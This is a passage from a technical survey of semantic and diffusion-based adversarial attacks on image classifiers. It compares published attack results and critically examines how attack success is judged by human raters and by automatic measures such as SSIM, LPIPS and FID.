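6. Pass the gradient back through the classifier and the generator, adjust the numbers to lower the loss, and return to step 2.

If the classifier scores a face 3.0 for "female", the correct label, and 1.0 for "male", the loss is 2.0. It reaches zero when the two scores are equal. Joshi and colleagues subtract the scores in the opposite order in their published formula, which would make the loss zero for every correctly classified face and give the search no gradient. Their attack works, so their code probably used the order given here.

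They found it hard to train one Fader Network on several attributes, so they also tried a cascade, which passes the face through several single-attribute networks in turn. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on 500 test faces. The last column shows its accuracy against an attacker who tries ten random settings and keeps the one that is worst for the classifier.

| Generator and attributes | After the search | Worst of ten random settings |
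|---|---|---|
| Fader: glasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader: age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Fader: nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader: glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader: age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Fader: glasses, age, smile | 3.0% | 87.0% |
| Cascade: glasses, age, nose shape | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| Cascade: age, nose shape, eye shape | 20.0% | 93.0% |
| AttGAN: glasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
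| AttGAN: the same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

Joshi and colleagues report that the classifier's accuracy without an attack was 99.7%, while the supplement to *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* gives 95.6%. This difference is small compared with the drop the attack caused. Editing one attribute reduced accuracy to 14–52%, and editing three attributes with one Fader Network reduced it to 1–3%. The supplement reports a similar pattern for an age classifier, with accuracy of 48–70% after one attribute was edited and 7–28% after three.

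The AttGAN results are less convincing. With five attributes, trying ten random settings cut accuracy to 32.8%, while the gradient search cut it only to 70.4%. The paper attributes the improvement of about 30 points in the last row to adding eyebrows as a sixth attribute. But an attacker who controls six attributes can leave the eyebrows unchanged and reuse the random five-attribute settings, so worst-case accuracy with six attributes is at most 32.8%. Both gradient figures therefore overstate the classifier's robustness, and much of the gain from the sixth attribute may come from how poorly the search did with five. Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient search has the same weakness on rotations.

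Joshi and colleagues conclude from the last column that the classifier tolerates the small errors a generator makes when it redraws a face. That is reasonable for most of the Fader Networks. With AttGAN, however, random settings alone cut accuracy to between 33% and 40%, so redrawing may cause some of the loss, as it may with IC-Light.

Some of the edits also affect the correct label. If a moustache is added to a woman's face, viewers may call the face male, and a classifier that does the same has made no mistake.

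### A pixel budget that allows almost anything

Joshi and colleagues compared their attack with pixel-norm attacks, whose budget they set to the largest pixel change that the three-attribute edits caused. That budget was 1.74 for pixel values from −1 to 1. This is 87% of the full range and about 55 times the usual ImageNet budget, which is 4/255 of the range.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
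| One-step gradient sign method | 91.6% |
| Rotations and shifts | 41.0% |
| Projected gradient descent | 26.2% |
| One attribute | 14.0% |
| Three attributes | 1.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, a stronger pixel-norm attack | 0.0% |

Joshi and colleagues say that their attacks outperform the one-step method and projected gradient descent, but the comparison is weak evidence that changing attributes is more effective than changing pixels. A budget of 1.74 allows an attacker to turn every face into the same grey square, which changes each value by at most 1. The classifier would then give every face the same label and be wrong about all faces of the other sex. An attack that leaves 91.6% accuracy under this budget is failing to find effective changes that the budget allows.

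### How much the number of controls matters

In the paper's results table, attacks that use more Fader attributes are more effective. One sentence in the analysis describes single-attribute attacks as more powerful, but this is probably a mistake, since the rest of the passage argues the opposite.

Joshi and colleagues tested two attacks on an artificial problem with 100 dimensions. They shrank ten handwritten digits to 10 by 10 pixels, added random noise to make 500 samples, and trained a two-layer network to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. One attack added any combination of k fixed patterns to the image. The other could only strengthen or weaken the k patterns already present. Accuracy fell as k grew. Adding patterns did more damage than rescaling them, which is unsurprising because rescaling cannot introduce a pattern that the image lacks. Setting negative pixel values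 to zero after an attack weakened both attacks, which the researchers found surprising and did not explain.

Their theorem covers a still simpler case. Points in two classes scatter around the centres θ* and −θ* with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results, and uses the sign of the total as the label. The attacker may add any combination of k fixed directions, provided no coordinate changes by more than ε. Write β for the probability that some allowed change causes an error. Then

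β ≤ exp(−(m − k·c·ε)² / (2σ²)), provided m ≥ k·c·ε

Here m, the average score of a point from the positive class, measures the classifier's margin for error. The constant c depends on the attacker's directions and the classifier's weights. The proof has three steps.

1. The limit ε on each coordinate also limits how far the attacker can move along each of the k directions.
2. Moving along one direction can therefore lower the score by at most c·ε, and moving along all k can lower it by at most k·c·ε.
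3. An error then requires the random noise to use up the remaining margin, m − k·c·ε, and Gaussian noise rarely strays that far.

With m = 4, σ = 1 and c·ε = 0.5, the bound on the error is about 1% for two directions, 14% for four and 61% for six. In practice c also changes with the choice of directions, so these figures only illustrate the formula.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on what an attacker with few controls can achieve, so it does not prove that an attacker with more controls will do better. It also applies only to linear classifiers, Gaussian data and attacks that add fixed patterns, and a generator that redraws a face does something more complicated. Joshi and colleagues say that the analysis does not apply directly to deep networks. The supplement restates the theorem with √k in place of k, which would be a stronger guarantee, but the proof there gives k.

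### Generating from scratch, mixing features, and changing texture

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), Song, Shu and colleagues generated images from scratch instead of editing photographs. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. Their generator turns random numbers and a class label into a picture of that class. The attacker fixes the class, for example "female", and searches for random numbers that produce a picture a gender classifier calls male. Since no original picture exists, the correct label is the class requested from the generator, so Song and colleagues paid online workers to check that the pictures looked natural and showed that class.

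*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) edits an existing face, one attribute at a time. It generates a fully edited version and then optimises a mixture of the generator's internal features for the original and edited faces, instead of searching for the best strength of the attribute. The mixture can vary from place to place, so the attacker has many more values to adjust than a single strength.

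Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, changed the colours and textures of photographs. Their colour attack, cAdv, uses a network that colourises greyscale photographs, and adjusts the colour hints given to that network. Their texture attack transfers the texture of another picture onto the photograph. Both can work on ordinary photographs of any subject, while attribute sliders need a generator trained on one kind of image, such as faces.

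### The steps of a diffusion attack

Diffusion models removed much of that restriction, because one model trained on varied images can redraw a dog, a teapot or a street. Most recent attacks use Stable Diffusion, which works on a latent, a compressed version of the image with 1/48 as many values. In *IDATA*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide an attack on a photograph X into six steps.

1. **Encode.** An encoder E compresses the photograph into a latent z₀ = E(X).
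2. **Add noise.** The program moves the latent part of the way towards pure noise, to z_τ = √ᾱ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) · noise. With ᾱ = 0.81, the result is 0.9 times the latent plus 0.44 times the noise. Attacks usually obtain z_τ by running the denoising steps in reverse, so that denoising it again leads back to nearly the same photograph.
3. **Alter.** The attacker adds a change δ to z_τ.
4. **Denoise.** The model removes the noise step by step, often guided by a text such as the name of the object.
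5. **Decode.** A decoder turns the finished latent into a picture.
6. **Classify.** The attacker computes the loss on this picture, passes the gradient back to δ, adjusts δ, and repeats from step 3.

The denoising in step 4 distinguishes this from a pixel-norm attack in a compressed space. The model has learned to turn noisy latents into natural images, so δ tends to appear as a slightly different texture or shape rather than as speckle. A noisier latent at the starting point τ lets the remaining steps alter more of the content, while a latent with little noise leaves only fine detail to change.

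In *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (ACA), Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) mapped a photograph to a latent and optimised the latent directly.

*AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2024) uses the classifier during step 4. At each denoising step, the program also moves the image slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's probability for a wrong label. It can start from pure noise and a class name, so, like Song and colleagues' attack, it needs no original photograph.

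As with a NeRF, passing the gradient back in step 6 takes a lot of memory to store intermediate results. Pan and colleagues avoid storing these results by running two linked copies of the latent. Each update changes one copy by an amount computed only from the other, which stays the same. The program can later recompute that amount and subtract it to recover the earlier state exactly, so it recreates the intermediate results when it needs them. In their test, this cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes with no loss of attack strength.

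### Transfer to other classifiers

Pan and colleagues used one classifier to create their images and tested them on ten others, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolutions nor attention. They used a standard set of 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. The table gives the average share of images that the ten other classifiers got wrong. PI-FGSM is a pixel-norm attack designed to transfer between classifiers.

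| Attack | Built on ResNet-50 | Built on Inception-v3 | Built on Swin-B | Built on MLP-Mixer-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-FGSM | 48.7% | 38.7% | 55.1% | 25.4% |
| Colour function of Laidlaw and Feizi | 39.4% | 31.3% | 38.4% | 31.3% |
| Bhattad and colleagues' colour attack | 40.9% | 26.8% | 46.0% | 27.3% |
| ACA | 60.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 55.2% |
| Pan and colleagues | 62.7% | 43.0% | 65.0% | 56.6% |

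These figures include the roughly 11% of photographs that the classifiers got wrong even before they were altered. Without those photographs, Pan and colleagues' success rate for images built on ResNet-50 is about 58%.

The two diffusion attacks transfer much better than the colour attacks, although the size of the advantage depends heavily on the network used to build the images. The diffusion attacks differ from each other by only 0.8 to 2.2 points, too little to matter much. Pan and colleagues' attack has a clearer advantage in keeping images close to the originals. On images built on ResNet-50, its average LPIPS distance was 0.133, compared with 0.378 for ACA.

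Their attack changes only the smooth, large-scale part of the latent. They argue that this improves transfer because different classifiers depend on similar large shapes but on different fine details. In their own ablation test, however, the restriction lowered the average success rate from 67.3% to 65.0%, while reducing the LPIPS distance from 0.159 to 0.138. So it seems to keep images closer to the originals but slightly reduce transfer.

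Diffusion attacks also survive attempts to clean the image. The defence DiffPure adds noise to each image and removes it with a diffusion model. On MLP-Mixer-B, it lowered the success rate of PI-FGSM, which doesn't use diffusion, by 41.5 points, but lowered that of two diffusion attacks, ACA and Pan and colleagues' attack, by only 15.8 and 6.8. Joshi and colleagues had raised a related point about DefenseGAN, a defence that replaces each image with the nearest one a GAN can produce. Their attack uses the generator to produce images that fool the classifier and are already within the generator's range.

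### Querying the target instead

In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked how much an attacker gains by querying the target classifier during denoising. Their attacker sees the classifier's probabilities but not its gradient.

They used the same 1,000 photographs and ran the last 5 of 20 denoising steps. At the starting latent and after each of the 5 steps, the program estimates which way to change the latent. In the most effective version, it does this by trying random directions u:

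estimated gradient = average of [S(z + ηu) − S(z)] / η · u

S is the logarithm of the target's probability for the strongest wrong label, and η is a small step size. ViewFool's search gradients use the same principle. The program then changes every number in the latent by a fixed amount in the estimated direction. It takes six such steps with up to 60 or 120 queries each, for a maximum of 360 or 720 queries per image.

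Chen and colleagues compared this with ACA and with Adversary Preferences Alignment (APA), a 2025 method that treats staying close to the original and fooling the classifier as competing preferences. APA first fine-tunes the diffusion model to reproduce the photograph faithfully, then optimises the latent or the text guidance against a substitute classifier. The table gives average accuracy over eleven classifiers and, in the last column, FID, which compares the overall statistics of a set of images with those of a reference set. Lower FID is better, and the unaltered photographs score 57.8.

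| Attack | Queries to the target | Accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| ACA | 0 | 38.6% | 64.8 |
| APA, version SG | 0 | 28.0% | 65.2 |
| APA, version GC | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| The same | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| The same, guided towards the runner-up label | 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |

The 720-query attack outperforms every transfer-based attack, and its images are closer to real photographs by this measure. But it needs hundreds of queries per image and a target that returns its probabilities. APA's 17.7% is more relevant for an attacker who can make only a few queries before a monitoring system detects the attack.

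FID is calculated over a whole set of images, so it doesn't measure whether a particular picture still shows its subject. It also depends on the set-up. For ACA, Chen and colleagues measured 64.8, while Pan and colleagues measured between 76.6 and 85.3 on the same photographs, although both teams obtained 57.8 for the unaltered originals.

The attack in the last row also steers the diffusion model, at each step, towards the class that the target ranks highest after the correct one. This halves the remaining accuracy but raises FID by about 8 points, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can bring features of the wrong class into the picture. If a photograph of a wolf begins to look like a husky, the label "husky" may no longer be an error. Their alternative searches for a tiny change to the text guidance. With 60 queries per round for the latent and up to 61 extra per step for the text,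 it left 15.4% accuracy at an FID of 60.1.

Steering by text alone does little to reduce accuracy. Text steering towards the runner-up class left ResNet-50 with 85.2% accuracy and a vision transformer with 88.8%, while changing only the latent left them with 20.8% and 24.0%. Nearly all the loss of accuracy comes from the latent, where the attacker has thousands of numbers to adjust.

Adversarial training against pixel noise did not help much either. Four classifiers trained this way averaged 83.2% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 9.6% after the 720-query attack without guidance.

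### When the target returns only a label

Many commercial services return a label without probabilities. Chen and colleagues adapted Latent-HSJA, an existing attack for this situation, which starts from an image of another class and moves along the border between the two labels towards the original. It left ResNet-50 with 37.9% accuracy using 360 queries and 45.2% using 7,200.

The attack gets weaker with more queries because it moves the image closer to the original while keeping it on the classifier's decision boundary. Saving the image as an ordinary file rounds each colour value to a whole number from 0 to 255, which often restores the correct label. An attack evaluated only on unrounded values could therefore look more successful than it would be in use.

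*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* also needs only labels. It encodes the photograph x as a latent z_s, searches for an altered latent z, and adds only the difference between the two decoded pictures to the photograph:

x* = x + G(z) − G(z_s)

Detail that the encoder loses is missing from both decoded pictures and largely cancels out, so the photograph stays sharp. On 200 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly, the average Euclidean change needed to alter the label was 7.3 after 1,000 queries and 2.4 after 10,000. The second figure is below the usual pixel-norm budget of 3. People would hardly notice changes this small, so the attack is semantic only in how it searches for them.

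For a given photograph, adding a difference between two decoded pictures lets the attacker search at most k dimensions, where k is the size of the latent, because G(z_s) is fixed and only z can vary. The paper claims up to 2k dimensions, but its proof applies to the set of all differences between two decoded pictures, where both latents can vary. The good results probably come from keeping the photograph's own detail and from an efficient search.

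The same attack fooled a gender classifier on 100 faces, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.111 after 1,000 queries and 0.010 after 10,000. This is the closest recent counterpart to Joshi and colleagues' experiment, but it targeted a larger network and had no access to its gradient. It does not show how recent face classifiers would respond to attribute sliders.

### Putting a second object in the picture

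The attacks so far are mostly untargeted, and targeted ones often do not transfer. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) paired each of 20 subjects, such as a specific cat or backpack, with 30 ImageNet classes, for a total of 600 attacks. They fine-tuned the image generator FLUX on a few photographs of each subject, then guided it so that ResNet-50 would output the chosen class.

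This worked on ResNet-50 in 93.3% of cases, but other classifiers ranked the chosen class in their top five only 2.2% of the time. Strong guidance also distorted the subject, so Jiang and colleagues added a second, less prominent object, which they call a carrier, to the background to absorb part of the change.

The idea relies on the attack rescaling the gradient for the whole picture to a fixed total length at each step. Suppose the gradient has length 3 on the subject and 4 on the rest of the picture. The total length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the subject receives 3/5, or 60%, of the step's length. If a carrier adds a gradient of length 12 in its own region, the total becomes 13 and the subject's share falls to 23%. Jiang and colleagues prove in general that adding a carrier reduces the subject's share, assuming the carrier leaves the gradient on the subject unchanged.

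In a test with stronger guidance, every version fooled ResNet-50 in all 600 cases, but the subject's appearance changed less with a carrier. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the subject scored 0.79 without a carrier and 0.98 with the best version that used one.

The next table shows how transfer in the main test depended on the carrier. In the first three carrier rows, the program pastes the subject onto a newly generated background. In the last row, it redraws the original picture's background.

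| Carrier | Chosen class first on ResNet-50 | Chosen class in top five on other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 2.2% |
| Different object that shares some features with the chosen class | 96.5% | 7.2% |
| The same kind of object with more of those features | 98.3% | 15.2% |
| Object of the chosen class | 98.0% | 34.2% |
| Object of the chosen class, background redrawn | 99.7% | 52.1% |

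The results in the last two rows are hard to count as errors. If the chosen class is "hummingbird" and the picture shows a dog with a hummingbird behind it, a classifier that includes "hummingbird" in its top five guesses is partly right. Jiang and colleagues checked for this on ResNet-50 by excluding pictures that had the chosen class among the top five guesses before the attack, and the success rate barely changed. They did not apply this correction to the transfer column of their main results, so the 7.2% for a different object is the fairest estimate of how much a carrier helps an attack transfer to other classifiers.

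Three people per image picked the main subject from four labels, and the majority chose the intended subject in 5,398 of 5,400 images. People therefore still see the cat or backpack as the main content, but this does not settle whether the second label is wrong, because someone who picks "cat" may also see the hummingbird behind it.

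## Deciding whether an attack has succeeded

An attack on an image with correct label y succeeds if the classifier no longer outputs y but people still see y. A program can check the classifier's output, but checking what people see requires human judges, and many papers report success rates without this second check. Fazlija and colleagues reviewed papers on unrestricted attacks and found that many never assessed the altered images and that others relied only on automatic scores.

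### What to ask the judges

To test whether an altered image keeps its original label, a study has to ask viewers what the image shows. Many studies have instead asked whether the image looks tampered with, or which of two images looks more real. Viewers will notice that a bright green dog has been altered and still call it a dog. A generator may also turn a wolf into a husky so realistic that nobody would suspect tampering, even though the label "wolf" is now wrong.

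| Study | Question | When an altered picture passes |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Does it contain a bird? Does it contain a bicycle? | All judges, at least three, are certain |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Which label from a list fits? | The majority of four judges picks the correct label |
| Jiang and colleagues | Which of four labels describes the main subject? | The majority of three judges picks the intended subject |
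| Fazlija and colleagues | How modified does it look? | The average rating is within 0.2 points of that of real photographs |

The answers that judges can choose from affect the result. Jiang and colleagues offered the intended subject, the attack's target class and two unrelated labels, with no "I can't tell" option. A judge who guesses at random picks the intended subject a quarter of the time, and one who can barely make out the picture may reach the same answer by elimination. Each of their three judges chose the intended subject for more than 99.7% of images, so guessing had little effect. If an attack's images were harder to recognise, a rate of 70% would be difficult to interpret, because some of those answers could be guesses.

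The rule for combining judges' answers also matters. Suppose each of three judges wrongly rejects 5% of good images, independently of the others. A unanimity rule would then reject about 14% of the good images, while majority voting would reject less than 1%. Researchers can measure this background error rate by mixing unaltered images in with the altered ones. In the snow study, for example, judges also mislabelled nearly 5% of the clean images, so the snow accounts for only about half of the 10% of snowy images that failed.

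### A contest with human referees

The strictest of these checks comes from a contest that Brown and colleagues proposed, in which a model would answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers would have full access to the model. Every week the organisers would publish the submissions and send them to at least three judges. A judge could answer "definitely" only when confident that no other judge would disagree.

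An image counts only if every judge is sure that it shows one of the two objects and not the other. The object must be real, not a toy or painting, and must fill at least half of the picture with no part cut off or hidden. A defender who finds the picture ambiguous can appeal to a review board.

These rules would reject many fair attacks, such as a bicycle half hidden by a fence. They suit the contest described in Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, where a single valid image breaks a model, because an attacker whose image is rejected can submit a similar one. A success rate measured with the same rules would be too low.

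A model could avoid all mistakes by always abstaining, so the organisers also required it to label 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures without error, and let it abstain on the rest. The first model to go 90 days without a successful attack would win half of the prize money.

The organisers planned to open the contest once a model had withstood a warm-up of three fixed attacks. One tried a grid of rotations and shifts. The other two, SPSA and the boundary attack, were pixel-norm attacks that use only the model's outputs. SPSA estimates the gradient from small random changes to the image, while the boundary attack, like Latent-HSJA, follows the border between two labels towards the original image. The table gives accuracy from the leaderboard of Brown and colleagues at 80% coverage, because the contest lets models abstain on up to 20% of images.

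| Model and date of entry | Unaltered | Rotation and shift grid | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet, September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| ResNet trained on birds and bicycles, October 2018 | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The contest seems never to have opened. In April 2020, according to a copy of the project page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the organisers were verifying the last entry in the table and preparing to launch. As of December 2025, the code of Brown and colleagues had last been changed in September 2020. The rules therefore remain a proposal, and the perfect score applies to three attacks that the defenders knew in advance.

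### Whether viewers notice the change

The SCOOTER study of Fazlija and colleagues is the most careful measurement of whether altered images look untouched. They selected 2,966 ImageNet photographs that each show exactly one listed object and that their target classified correctly. The target was a ResNet-50 trained against pixel noise of up to 4/255. They then ran six attacks on it:

- the hue and saturation shift of Hosseini and Poovendran;
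- cAdv, the colour attack of Bhattad and colleagues;
- Natural Color Fool, which recolours each region of a picture with colours typical of such regions in real photographs;
- ACA, the diffusion attack of Chen, Li and colleagues;
- DiffAttack, another diffusion attack, which uses the model's attention maps to hold the structure of the picture in place;
- AdvPP, which samples images that balance fooling the classifier against staying close to the meaning of the original.

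Invitations went to 599 people through an online service. Participants first had to pass a five-image test for colour blindness and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The colour test excluded 104 people, although all had reported normal colour vision. Many of them had not chosen "I don't see a digit" when it was the correct answer, which suggests carelessness rather than colour blindness.

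Participants who passed rated 106 pictures on a five-point scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Fifty were untouched photographs, fifty were successful attacks, and six were attention checks. In total, 346 people gave usable ratings.

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to compare the ratings of attacked and real images. The test starts from the assumption that the two averages differ by more than 0.2 points, and an attack passes only if the data rule out both a gap above 0.2 and a gap below −0.2. They based this limit on how much the average for real photographs varied when they simulated smaller studies. They chose this test over an ordinary significance test because a small study often misses a real difference, so finding none would prove little.

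| Attack | Success against the ResNet-50 | Rating, attacked images | Rating, real images | Gap | Attacked images that GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 29.5% |
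| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 61.4% |

No attack passed, since even the smallest gap, for AdvPP, is more than five times the limit. The choice of target probably made the changes easier to see, because an attacker has to make coarser changes to fool a network that withstands faint noise.

Real photographs scored about 0.9 or 1.0 in four of the studies but only 0.59 when shown alongside AdvPP images, although they came from the same collection. Viewers who struggle to spot the fakes apparently start to doubt the real photographs too. Ratings from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the same people also rated real pictures in each study.

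Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success rate and its visibility are unrelated. But among their six attacks, the more visible ones tended to succeed more often, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. Six attacks are too few to settle this, but the pattern is plausible because an attack that changes more of the picture has more ways to fool the classifier.

The participants never said what the pictures showed, so the study doesn't measure how many pictures still matched their original labels. Viewers might recognise the subject in nearly every recoloured picture they rated as modified. The ratings don't matter for attackers who don't mind visible changes, such as the pirate streaming a boxing match.

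### Adjusting the success rate

Here is an invented example. A classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack changes its answer on 720 of the 900. The raw attack success rate is 720/900, or 80%. Judges then examine the 720 altered images and reject 15% of them because they no longer see the original subject. That removes 108 images and leaves 612, so the adjusted rate is 612/900, or 68%:

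adjusted rate = raw rate × (1 − share rejected) = 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68

The check also raises accuracy under attack from 180/1,000 (18%) to 288/1,000 (28.8%) if the 108 rejected images count as failed attacks.

The adjusted rate is less certain if judges see only a sample. If they examine 100 of the 720 images and reject 15, the true rejection rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 22%, which puts the adjusted rate between about 62% and 74%.

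Subtracting the rejected images can also understate what an attacker could do. Most searches stop at the first setting that changes the classifier's answer. If judges reject the resulting image, a gentler setting might still have fooled the classifier while keeping the subject recognisable. A researcher who sees many rejections should therefore narrow the allowed range Θ and run the search again.

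### What automatic measures compute

People are expensive. Fazlija and colleagues estimate about £215 to test one attack, so many researchers use automatic measures instead.

Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares an altered image with its original in small windows. For each window, the program computes the average brightness of the two versions (m₁ and m₂), their variances (v₁ and v₂) and their covariance c, which is high when light and dark fall in the same places. With brightness running from 0 to 1, the score is

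(2m₁m₂ + 0.0001)(2c + 0.0009) / ((m₁² + m₂² + 0.0001)(v₁ + v₂ + 0.0009))

The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. If a picture has stripes one pixel wide with brightness 0.2 and 0.6, brightening it by 30/255 gives a score of about 0.97. Shifting it sideways by one pixel gives about −0.98, almost the lowest possible score, although a viewer sees the same stripes. Erasing a small bird that takes up 3% of a photograph gives about 0.97, the same as the harmless brightening, even if the windows over the bird score 0.

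LPIPS compares two images' activations at several layers of a neural network. It scales the activation vector at each position to the same length, squares the differences between the two images, and multiplies them by fitted weights. It then averages over positions and sums over layers. LPIPS tolerates small shifts better than SSIM does, but a new camera angle still gives a large distance even when the object is easy to recognise. No LPIPS cut-off separates the images that keep their label from those that lose it.

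LPIPS is also weak evidence that images look natural when the attack has optimised it. Pan and colleagues include LPIPS in the loss that their search minimises, then cite a low LPIPS to show that their images look natural. Their FID is better evidence because the search did not optimise it directly. For images built using ResNet-50, it was 59.8, close to the 57.8 of untouched photographs.

FID measures the distance between the altered images and the reference images, using the means and covariances of each set's activations in the Inception classifier. For a single activation, the distance is (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where m is the mean and s the standard deviation. Because FID compares whole sets rather than individual images, it can miss an attack that makes every label wrong. If a collection had equal numbers of cat and dog photographs and an attack swapped each cat with a dog without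 changing the labels, every label would be wrong, but the two sets would be identical and FID would be 0.

Distances of this kind also come out higher when a set has few images, which probably distorted one of the comparisons in SCOOTER. Fazlija and colleagues computed a Fréchet distance, the formula behind FID, from DINOv2 activations, and it ranked the attacks in almost the opposite order to people. The sets contained only successful attacks, so they differed greatly in size.

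| Attack | Images, approximately | Gap in human ratings | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 2,730 | 2.72 | 147 | 0.067 |
| cAdv | 910 | 2.59 | 548 | 0.074 |
| DiffAttack | 1,340 | 2.39 | 696 | 0.408 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 1.87 | 793 | 0.235 |
| Hosseini and Poovendran | 420 | 1.98 | 1,329 | 0.041 |
| AdvPP | 240 | 1.11 | 1,865 | 0.049 |

The Fréchet distance rises almost steadily as the number of images falls. The usual estimate of the kernel distance, which compares the same activations in another way, does not have this bias, and it places AdvPP above Natural Color Fool, which matches people's judgments. Its results still differ from people's judgments of DiffAttack and ACA. Neither measure can replace human viewers, but the Fréchet distance's complete reversal of people's ranking may be due more to the number of images than to the images themselves.

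No-reference scores, such as NIMA and NIQE, can be computed without the original picture. NIQE measures how far the local brightness patterns in a picture depart from those in undistorted photographs. Both may give the husky as good a score as the wolf it replaced. In the relighting and recolouring studies, some attacked pictures did as well as the originals on such scores, or better.

Fazlija and colleagues also compared human ratings of individual images with 15 measures that use the original image. The best measure, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with the ratings, and its correlation was near zero for three of the six attacks.

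### Letting a model judge

CLIP cannot be used to check the labels when it is also the target of the attack. The check would test which label text the altered image matches best, but an attack succeeds only when CLIP no longer matches the image to the correct label. In the invented example, the check would therefore reject all 720 successful attacks, and the adjusted rate would be 0%.

A different version of CLIP would share some of the target's errors. If it were also fooled by 60% of the 612 images on which people still see the subject, it would wrongly reject 367 of them and keep 245. It might also accept some of the 108 images that people reject. The resulting success rate would depend on how similar the two models are, and it could be too high or too low.

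A judge from another family of models is fairer, but people need to check it first. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same rating task as their participants. It rated 95.8% of real photographs as real, and for four attacks it rated about 90% or more of the altered images as modified. For AdvPP, the attack that people found hardest to spot, it caught 29.5%. Testing one attack costs at most about $5, so GPT-4o is useful as a first screen. If it flags most of the pictures, people probably would too, but if it does not, researchers still need to ask people. The task tested how well GPT-4o spots alterations, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would judge labels.

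Jiang and colleagues used SAM 3, a model that finds and outlines named objects, to check whether the subject was still in the picture after an attack. For NatADiff, an attack that steers a diffusion model towards features shared by two classes, they reported a success rate of 98.8% at the stronger setting. But SAM 3 found the subject in both the clean and the attacked picture in only 306 of 600 pairs. SAM 3 may have missed some subjects that people would recognise, but the 98.8% is clearly a poor measure of how often the original label still applied to the attacked picture.

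At the weaker setting, 191 pairs failed the check. In 157 of them, SAM 3 could not find the subject even in the clean picture, so most of the failures came from the generator, which Jiang and colleagues had adapted to draw specific subjects, and not from the attack.

### Pictures with more than one correct label

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but many photographs show objects from several of its classes. A picture of a dog with a tennis ball may be labeled only "dog". If an attack darkens the dog slightly and the classifier then predicts "tennis ball", a program counts the attack as a success, although the new prediction is also correct. Wrong labels cause the same problem. If a wolf is mislabeled "husky" and the classifier has learned the mistake, an attack that changes its prediction to "wolf" also counts as a success, although it has corrected an error.

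Fazlija and colleagues avoid this by using only images with exactly one correct label. In the invented example, suppose that 100 of the 900 images show two listed objects and that 90 of the 612 accepted successes come from these. Excluding these images gives a rate of 522/800, or 65%. Researchers who want to keep them can also ask the judges whether the classifier's new label fits something in the image.

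When an attack adds an object to an image, it is essential to check whether the classifier has simply named that object. Jiang and colleagues tested how much their attack depends on the second object it places in the background. They covered the visible part of that object with white and ran ResNet-50 again. Of 1,130 successful attacks, 597 (52.8%) no longer produced the chosen class. The figure was 54.6% when the object belonged to the chosen class, so in more than half of those cases the classifier may simply have named something that was there. But covering an object of a different class had nearly the same effect, at 51.0%, so the white patch could also have disturbed the attack in other ways.

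### Testing the classifier fairly

Judges can only assess the errors that the attacker's search has found, so a poor search makes the classifier look safer than it is. A poor baseline can also make the search look more effective than it is. Suppose that a random setting fools the classifier on a given image with probability 0.1%. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n random settings succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, which is about 98% for 4,000 tries. A search that uses 4,000 queries should therefore be compared with the best of 4,000 random settings, not the average one. In the 2019 attack on a face classifier, ten random settings beat the gradient search when five attributes could vary.

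Using several kinds of search guards against the weaknesses of any one. Gradient search missed most of the errors that a grid search found for rotations, and random search found few of the errors that gradient search found for snow. An image should count as a success for the attacker if any of the searches fools the classifier on it. For example, if gradient search fools the classifier on 300 of 900 images and a grid search on 400, with 150 in common, the attacker succeeds on 550 images, or 61%, compared with 33% for gradient search alone and 44% for the grid alone.

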